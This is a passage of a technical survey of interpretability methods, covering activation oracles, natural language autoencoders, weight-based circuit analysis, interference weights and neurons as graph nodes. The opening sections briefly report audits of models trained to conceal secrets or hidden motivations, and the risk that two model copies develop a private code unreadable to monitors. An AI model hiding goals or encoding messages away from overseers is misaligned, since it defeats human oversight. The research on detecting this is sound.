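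Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the oracles could uncover facts that other researchers had trained models to conceal. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. Across four auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method of this kind. This is impressive because the oracle had never seen activations from a model with a secret. But the scores measure whether the oracle finds the right information, and they don't depend on how the model computed it.

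Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) made two copies of a language model. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation $\hat h$. They first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then trained them together to minimize $\|h-\hat h\|^2$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning that rewards good reconstructions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it first learned, because the two copies could otherwise develop a code that people can't read.

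The score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8, each at a single layer roughly two-thirds of the way through the network.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motivation behind a model's odd behaviours, without access to the data that had caused them. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% without one. However, the autoencoder's explanations sometimes contain made-up details about the text, and Anthropic's researchers rely on recurring themes more than on single claims. The method also takes a lot of compute, since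 it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the reconstruction score is the wrong measure, because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. A false rumour can likewise make clear who it is about. The paper contrasts this with a test in which researchers edited an explanation to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and added the resulting difference in activations to the model. The model then ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. This result is evidence about the model's computation, but it came from an intervention.

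*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the distinction on one publicly released autoencoder, using its own reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor picked the true explanation of an activation over explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It picked the true explanation over the same explanation with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is not clearly better than guessing. Rewording an explanation without changing its meaning made little difference, so a private code between the two copies of the model does not explain the weak result.

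*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also distinguishes good reconstruction from faithfulness, and assesses the faithfulness of each claim in an explanation. This stricter standard still doesn't cover whether an explanation describes the model's later computation, which a circuit graph has to capture.

Some research has nevertheless shifted from seeking complete maps towards using these tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proven difficult, while translating activations into text worked well enough to be the basis for monitors in daily use, but not well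 enough to be the main defence.

Lindsey also cites the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down, and investigations of misbehaviour that depend on what a model was "thinking". A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team. Two of the best-equipped teams are therefore putting less effort into finding a full map, but this is weak evidence that one is impossible, because both teams were responding to urgent needs as well as to the difficulty of the older goal.

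### Why a description is not a list of edges

A description of an activation identifies the information present at one place in the network, but not which earlier units put it there or which later units use it. Describing every layer and drawing an edge wherever the same information appears twice would produce a correlation graph whose nodes are verbal descriptions. It would have the same problem as other correlation graphs when several units carry copies of the same information.

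An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows how much can depend on the missing edges. When asked for the colour of grass in one word, a Claude model activates two features that both seem to mean "green". They respond to similar texts and promote similar tokens. Suppressing one of them changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other doesn't change the answer. The second feature feeds later features for hexadecimal colour codes, which specify colours on web pages. When the model is asked about the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changes the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

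The experimenters then collected ten groups of similar-looking features in which only one affected the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. They scored the position of the right feature from 0 for first place to 1 for last, so random guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that activate each feature most strongly, the score was 0.457. Adding the tokens each feature promotes improved it to 0.446, and adding instead a list of the later features it connects to improved it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, the score was 0.355, still far from reliable. The lists of connections came from virtual weights adjusted for how often the features were active together, so they relied on more than recordings.

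## Reading connections from the weights

The lists of later features that improved Claude's ranking came largely from multiplying weight matrices, which doesn't require running the model. Because weights stay the same for every input, an edge read from them is a better candidate for a global graph than one measured on a single prompt. But the multiplication produces an enormous number of edges and doesn't show which ones matter.

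### Products along the residual stream

Suppose a residual stream has only two dimensions. Three early units write to it and three later units read from it. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the directions the early units write, and the rows of $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ are the directions the later units read:

$$W_{\mathrm{in}}W_{\mathrm{out}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

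The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the virtual weight from early unit $j$ to later unit $i$. The third early unit therefore excites the third later unit with a weight of 2 and inhibits each of the other two later units with a weight of −1.

The same multiplication can connect a model's input to its output. Elhage and colleagues began with a transformer that has no layers, only a matrix $W_E$ that turns tokens into vectors and a matrix $W_U$ that turns vectors into scores for the next token. The product $W_UW_E$ is a table of how strongly each token promotes each possible next token. In larger models, this table is one path among many, and it often includes pairs that general grammar rules don't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

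### The two circuits of an attention head

An attention head has four weight matrices, but they act only in two pairs. If $x_i$ is the stream at position $i$, the head computes

$$\text{score}_{ij}=x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j,\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j,$$

where a function called softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into the attention pattern $A_{ij}$, a set of positive shares that add up to 1. The product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ is the query-key or QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product $W_OW_V$ is the output-value or OV circuit, which determines what attending there adds to the stream. Multiplying by $W_E$ and $W_U$ at the ends turns both into tables over the vocabulary.

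In a one-layer model without MLPs, these tables describe everything the heads do. Elhage and colleagues read them as rules of the form "if *keep* came earlier and the current word is *in*, raise the score of *mind*". One table covers where a head attends and another covers what it outputs, so a head that promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They found many such bugs in the tables. Exposing these bugs is an advantage of reading weights, since a search that starts from a chosen task would be unlikely to look for them.

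The tables are too big to read in full: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the OV table for one head has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues summarised the tables by their eigenvalues, where a positive value indicates a group of tokens whose scores rise when the head attends to them. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mostly copying. They didn't regard the measure as conclusive, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores.

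Weights also give a score for the edge between two heads. The extent to which head 2 uses head 1's output to decide where to attend is

$$\frac{\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F},$$

minus the value expected for random matrices, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In a two-layer model, this score pointed to the link between the previous-token head and the induction heads. (A software bug affected the figure that Elhage and colleagues first published, and they later corrected it.) Chains in which one head passes on what another has moved looked negligible, but many weak chains could still have mattered together. To rule that out, they reran the model with these chains ablated and found that the loss barely changed. So even for a two-layer model without MLPs, they used interventions to check what they had read from the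 weights.

### Virtual weights between transcoder features

MLP blocks are harder because a nonlinear function sits between their two matrices. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the block's neurons with features. Each feature has an encoder direction $e$, which it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder direction $d$, which it writes. The virtual weight from a source feature $s$ to a later target $t$ at the same position is $d_s\cdot e_t$. Attribution graphs multiply this weight by the source's activation $a_s$, but the weight is the same for every input.

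*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used fixed connections of this kind to study how GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later year. Multiplying a feature's encoder by the token vectors shows which years activate it, and multiplying its decoder by $W_U$ shows which years it promotes. The results suggested that a few features in one MLP block each respond to a range of years and promote the years that follow. An ablation experiment supported this. Keeping a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to recover as much.

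*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) makes a more ambitious claim about vision transformers, which process images. It argues that the weights of a cross-layer transcoder contain a global view of how concepts interact, so researchers can read circuits directly from the weights instead of averaging measurements over a large dataset.

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested how well weights alone explain what activates a feature. Their method, WeightLens, keeps only the connections that are unusually large for a given feature and traces them back through earlier features to individual tokens. It then runs the model on each of these tokens and discards those that don't activate the feature. At least one token remained for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma, the resulting descriptions were generally at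 least as clear as those based on recorded activations, but the features were more likely to also activate on inputs the descriptions didn't cover.

WeightLens does its check with an ordinary run of the model, so it needs neither probes nor interventions. However, most of the features it misses depend on context, and such features are common in the middle layers, where much of the interesting computation probably happens.

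### Edges that change with the input

Context matters because some of the factors in an edge are not weights. If a source feature is active at position $j$ and its target is at position $i$, the contribution through one attention head is

$$a_s\,A_{ij}\,\big(e_t^{\top}W_OW_V\,d_s\big).$$

The part in brackets is fixed, but the attention $A_{ij}$ can range from almost 0 to almost 1. Since attention is never negative, the edge through a single head has the same sign on every prompt. But if two heads carry the same feature with opposite signs, the sum of their edges can be positive on one prompt and negative on another.

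The attention pattern also has causes that ordinary edges can't represent. An attention score depends on pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position, and softmax makes each key position's share of attention depend on the scores of all the others. The weights give a coefficient for each pair, $d_q^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,d_k$, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

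Normalisation is less of a problem because it changes the strength of an edge but not its sign. It divides the stream by a factor that depends on everything in the stream, so a virtual weight of 2 acts like 0.5 when the factor is 4 and like 0.2 when it is 10. Finally, a feature or neuron below its threshold stays at zero, so a small change in its input has no effect.

Attribution graphs avoid these complications by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation factors. This makes the direct effects exact, but each graph is valid for only one prompt. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) computes these effects with a single backward pass for each output token.

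### Singular vectors as candidate features

Transcoder features come from training on recorded activations. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, is a way to get candidate features from the weights themselves. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms, so a head's attention score becomes

$$x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j=\sum_k\sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x_i)(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

Each term is large when position $i$ contains the direction $u_k$ and position $j$ contains $v_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ scales the term. The $u_k$ are orthogonal to one another, and so are the $v_k$.

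SVD doesn't guarantee that these directions are features the network uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, investigated when they are. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and trained its attention head to attend when one feature appeared in the first token and another in the second. After training, the head had a single large singular value, and the two singular vectors for that value matched the two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, all the relevant features still aligned with singular vectors. These features had moved to right angles with one another, which reduced interference.

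Franco and colleagues also proved that, for a single pair, the trained head's singular vector is proportional to

$$(XX^{\top})^{-1}x_1,$$

where $x_1$ is the relevant feature and the columns of $X$ are all the features that the token can contain. If the features spread evenly in all directions, this is exactly $x_1$. Otherwise it is a distorted version, and the head's own weights don't contain the information needed to undo the distortion. If singular vectors do align with features, a few terms should account for most of each attention score, and Franco and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia. There is still a hard limit on the method. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions for computing attention, so it has at most 64 such pairs of directions, however many features affect it.

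SVD also works on OV matrices. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) converts their singular vectors into tokens to see what information some heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B carry. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) extended the approach to all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. In a head that helps with the Mary-and-John task, one direction separated names from words for actions, and another picked out the first token of the text. This suggests that a whole head is too coarse to be a single node in the circuit.

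However, the weights didn't show which directions the task needed. To find them, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi learned a mask that kept some directions and intervened on the rest, replacing their input with activations from a corrupted prompt. For the Mary-and-John task, the mask kept about 9% of the directions and reproduced the model's output much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values did. The match was still far from complete, with exact-match scores of 0.77 on this task and 0.33 on the task about years.

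### Bilinear layers

A different solution is to remove the nonlinear function that makes MLPs hard to read. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, $(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used the fact that any output of such a layer has the form

$$x^{\top}Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2,$$

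where the symmetric matrix $Q$ comes directly from the weights, and $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$ are its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The entries of $Q$ give the exact interaction between every pair of inputs.

For example, the product of two inputs acts as an AND gate on zeros and ones, and one can write it as

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

If only $x_1$ is on, the two terms cancel. If both are on, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

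Pearce and colleagues found nearly this structure in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. One output feature fires on negations such as "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good". Its matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66. Input features that promote negative words have almost no effect alone because the two terms cancel, but together with features for negation they activate the output feature. An approximation using only these two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. Pearce and colleagues picked this example by hand. But across three language models, most output features had a correlation above 0.75 with an approximation from two eigenvectors.

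They also took up a public challenge to discover the rule behind an image classifier's labels. The labels depended on how similar each image was to a secret picture of the digit 1 or to its negative. Other researchers had solved the original version using several methods and access to the data. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task and found the secret picture in its main eigenvector, without needing any data to extract it.

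This is the best evidence that weights can reveal nonlinear interactions exactly. Bilinear layers also perform almost as well as SwiGLU, a common MLP design. But $Q$ describes one output of one layer, so a researcher must first choose an output direction. In a classifier, each label provides one, but for the deeper language models Pearce and colleagues got the directions from sparse autoencoders trained on activations. Stacking layers also makes the algebra grow quickly, because the second layer multiplies quantities that are already products, so each term in its output can involve up to four inputs.

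### Why superposition creates unwanted edges

Suppose the three early units in the first example are features, and each should activate only its matching later unit. The ideal table would have three nonzero entries, all on the diagonal, so its rank would be 3. A product through a two-dimensional stream has rank 2 at most, so some unwanted entries are unavoidable. In the example, they are the −1s. These are interference weights, virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exist because many connections share few dimensions.

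Whether a given −1 counts as interference depends on the inputs and the task. If the later units apply ReLU and features 1 and 3 never occur together, the −1 from feature 3 to unit 1 doesn't matter, because unit 1 would be off anyway. If the features do occur together, unit 1 receives 1 − 1 = 0 and wrongly stays off, so the weight is harmful. But if the task requires feature 3 to suppress unit 1, the same weight is useful. The matrices are identical in all three cases, so analyzing them alone can't separate interference from useful connections.

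*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) compares two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed and ideal weights, and the second is the effect on the loss of removing each weight in turn. Both take too much compute to apply to every weight in a large model, which may have tens of millions of features and therefore hundreds of trillions of feature pairs.

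One of their experiments suggests a test that requires no interventions. They trained two toy models, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. In principle, a researcher could train a model twice and keep only the connections that recur. For a large language model, this would be extremely expensive and would also require matching features between the two models.

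Cheaper methods adjust each virtual weight $w_{s\to t}$ by how often the two features are active together. Expected residual attribution, or ERA, and its target-weighted version, TWERA, are

$$\mathrm{ERA}=w_{s\to t}\;\mathbb{E}\big[a_s\,\mathbf 1(a_t>0)\big],\qquad \mathrm{TWERA}=w_{s\to t}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\,a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a dataset and $\mathbf 1(a_t>0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Both need only the weights and recordings of normal runs. However, if one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, and both measures give the connection a score of zero. Golimblevskaia and colleagues add that TWERA often differs greatly from the raw weights, which makes it sensitive to the choice of dataset.

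### Every virtual weight in a small transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested these ideas on a trained transformer small enough to write out in full. The model has one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, which removes one way for edges to vary with the input. The researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus a correction for its errors, and multiplied out the weights to get every connection between tokens, features and outputs. The model's inputs are 4,096 possible tokens and 1,024 positions, 5,120 in total.

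| Connection | Size of table | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Input to output | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Feature to output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Input to output through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Input to feature through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Query-key | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

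These weights can be misleading when read directly. For example, the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which it sees as several tokens, by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. No single path ranks "E" first. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

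Turner and colleagues measured each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to output token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. Suppose a source is active with strength 1 on 1% of tokens. A weight of 2 to an output with a probability of 0.1 has an effectiveness of 0.0018. A weight of 4 to an output with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.00000008, which is over 20,000 times less, although the weight is twice as large.

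Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is ablated, so a harmful weight has a negative score. For weights that end at an output token, Turner and colleagues derived an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big)+s\,w\,\mathbf 1(j\text{ is the correct token})\Big].$$

Because "utions" is never correct after "IN", the second term is always zero. The first term is negative for any positive weight, so the weight can only do harm. The most effective weights from "IN" are about a thousand times as effective. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, both plausible continuations.

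Large weights can be helpful or misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promote parts of Chinese characters and are very helpful, but for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, they point to Arabic script. Another feature fires mainly at line breaks in code, and its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text. These inputs barely matter, because an opposite signal arrives through attention and the sum is almost constant. Inhibition from other whitespace tokens matters much more, since it stops the feature from firing on them.

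Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The most effective weights were all helpful, and the top weight of each type was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight of that type. At intermediate levels, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so no cut-off on effectiveness separates the two.

They then deleted weights, starting with the least effective. Deleting 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. These increases are small, given that training had improved the model's loss by about 4.9 nats over random guessing. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, and performance was much worse when they kept only 1%, roughly the size of the original model.

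A more accurate filter would probably not help much. Turner and colleagues found that 47.6% of a random sample of 7,765 weights had positive average helpfulness, and tens of per cent were still helpful when they counted only statistically clear cases. Counting every helpful weight is a strict standard, because many of them hardly matter. They estimated that 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but preserving 99% would take 13.6%. These estimates assume that the effects of separate deletions add up. Turner and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the basis (the choice of units), more than the filtering method.

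### Whether a better basis would be enough

A good basis can make a graph much smaller. Suppose each of 100 French word endings promotes each of 200 tokens that begin a new word. A graph of individual tokens needs 20,000 edges to show this. A graph with one unit for "French word ending" and another for "start of a new word" needs a single edge, plus 300 links that record which tokens belong to each group. Turner and colleagues expect regularities of this kind, such as languages and parts of speech, to make the model sparser in a basis that nobody has found yet. Pearce and colleagues provide some evidence for this, because they found that a few eigenvectors could often replace a large table of interactions.

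But the limit on rank applies to any set of units that communicate through the same stream. In a stream of 256 dimensions, at most 256 features can each have a private connection to a single partner without creating other connections. A basis with more units avoids interference only if its connections fall into a small number of groups, as in the French example, and a network's real connections may not. The limit also applies to learned pieces of the weights, where Turner and colleagues expect similar interference, and to the network's own neurons, which also outnumber the dimensions of the stream.

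A better basis may not require interventions, however. Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for every weight from ordinary runs on about 537 million tokens, without rerunning an altered model. For weights into features, they computed what the feature's activation would have been without the weight, which is a small hypothetical intervention. The formula for helpfulness gives the exact result of an ablation at the output without carrying it out. Only the helpfulness of the deeper connections required real ablations. Every step needed data, including the transcoder, which was trained on recorded activations. The most promising alternative to interventions is therefore to combine the weights with recordings of ordinary runs.

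One could also object that the filtering is unnecessary. If the full circuit topology is the complete graph of which units affect which others, then it includes any interference weight that changes the output. On this strict reading, Turner and colleagues had all the direct connections for their chosen units as soon as they multiplied the matrices, but not in a graph that a person could read. Olah and colleagues are unsure whether it is safe to leave interference weights out. They mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. If it is right, a graph without these weights could miss the connections that an attacker would exploit.

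## Whether individual neurons can serve as the nodes

If the main obstacle to a readable graph is the choice of units, as Turner and colleagues concluded, the simplest remedy would be to use units the network already has, such as its neurons. A graph of neurons needs no second network to define its nodes and has no error terms for activity that a dictionary missed. Neurons are also mathematically distinctive because the nonlinear function in an MLP block acts on each one separately, so rotating their values before that step would generally change what the block computes. The residual stream has no such step to single out individual directions.

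In most recent language models, an MLP neuron has two input directions, $g$ and $u$, and one output direction, $w$. If $x$ is the residual stream after normalisation, the neuron computes an activation $a$ and adds $aw$ to the stream, where

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate, which is almost closed when $g\cdot x$ is very negative. The activation can have either sign, so researchers often describe a neuron's positive and negative "poles" separately, but the direction $w$ never changes. If neurons are the right nodes, the list of nodes is complete from the start, and the edges begin as products of each $w$ with the $g$ and $u$ of later neurons.

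### The case that neurons are already readable

Researchers turned away from neurons because so many looked polysemantic. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence. He included himself, since he co-wrote the 2020 paper with the most famous example.

That example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. It responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, which seem to have nothing in common. Cammarata now thinks they share a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the pointed fronts of bullet trains also activate the neuron, while round shapes suppress it. A 30 October revision to the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

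Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron takes on related jobs as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw the neuron only after training could easily mistake its inputs for an arbitrary mixture. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes another neuron that fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

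He also blames the design of early networks. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with later improvements to its architecture. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, where larger ones had several for different kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, the smaller versions should have had more of these mixed neurons.

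*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reaches the opposite conclusion about AlexNet, another early image classifier. Its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete and understandable explanations than its neurons did. But AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this result is weak evidence about newer designs.

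The essay's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. His 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison, in which he re-examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning for about 70%. The model was the same, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard, or both.

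### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single thing. He doesn't think the exact number matters much, because he cares more about why things share a neuron.

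The counting rule can greatly change how many jobs a neuron appears to have. *NeuronScope* (2026) used language-model agents to split each neuron's description into simple conditions and grouped the conditions by meaning. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it found about five groups per neuron. "iy" and "do it yourself" could easily count as two groups under such a rule and one job under Cammarata's.

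For a circuit graph, a neuron's effects matter more than whether its inputs resemble one another. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore examined what neurons contribute to the output. They used a tool called the J-lens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains that it measures how the final layer responds, on average, to a small nudge at an earlier layer $\ell$. If the matrix $J_\ell$ holds those average responses, then

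$$W_U J_\ell\, w$$

gives a score for how strongly the neuron's output direction promotes each token.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

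They also tested two other common objections to neurons. The first is that the representation of a concept changes from layer to layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, which should make edges between distant layers easier to interpret. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. This was true, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

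These results are more informative about a neuron's outgoing edges than its incoming ones. "Promotes John" is a good summary of what the neuron does, but a graph would also need to show how two unrelated topics activate it.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then clustered these small circuits into "modes". In the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

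They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because even a description as vague as "something about ships" would separate most passages about the Titanic from random text. In a harder test, the judge had to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. Where activations were strong, using the simulated values undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

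### Weak activations

Most of these results concern strong activations, and weak ones tend to be less specific. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also fires weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic that also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. If weak activations hardly affect the model, a description can safely leave them out.

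Tigges and colleagues tested this on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. On each forward pass, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and ablated the other 92.2%, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They did not ablate any neurons in another expert that is always on.

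inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted that shared expert too and found that Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

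| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of active neurons falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, which supports the claim that neurons become more selective as models grow. But the number of active neurons matters more for a graph. For a single token, 286,000 active neurons form about 40 billion pairs that could have an edge.

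The 2.9% is also an average, so weak activations could matter a great deal on a few unusual inputs without raising the average loss much. A full topology has to cover those inputs too.

### Small circuits with many edges

A single behaviour needs far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They scored every unit in Llama 3.1 8B, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit $C$, and set the rest to their average activations. If $m$ is the average difference in score between the right verb and the wrong one, then

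$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit ablated. For example, if these score differences are 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 4.2 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.8.

Circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfectly faithful, so neuron circuits can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP block's output instead of the neurons' activations, which alone made circuits about 100 times larger. Using activations was one improvement, and the other was RelP, a better way of estimating each neuron's effect that takes a single backward pass.

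The edges were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. That is too many for a person to inspect one at a time, although 200 neurons would be manageable.

They also traced how a version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that Anthropic researchers had found with transcoders in a different model. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. The matching groups are good evidence that neurons can reveal the same intermediate steps as learned features, though people still had to choose and group the neurons.

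### How neurons work together

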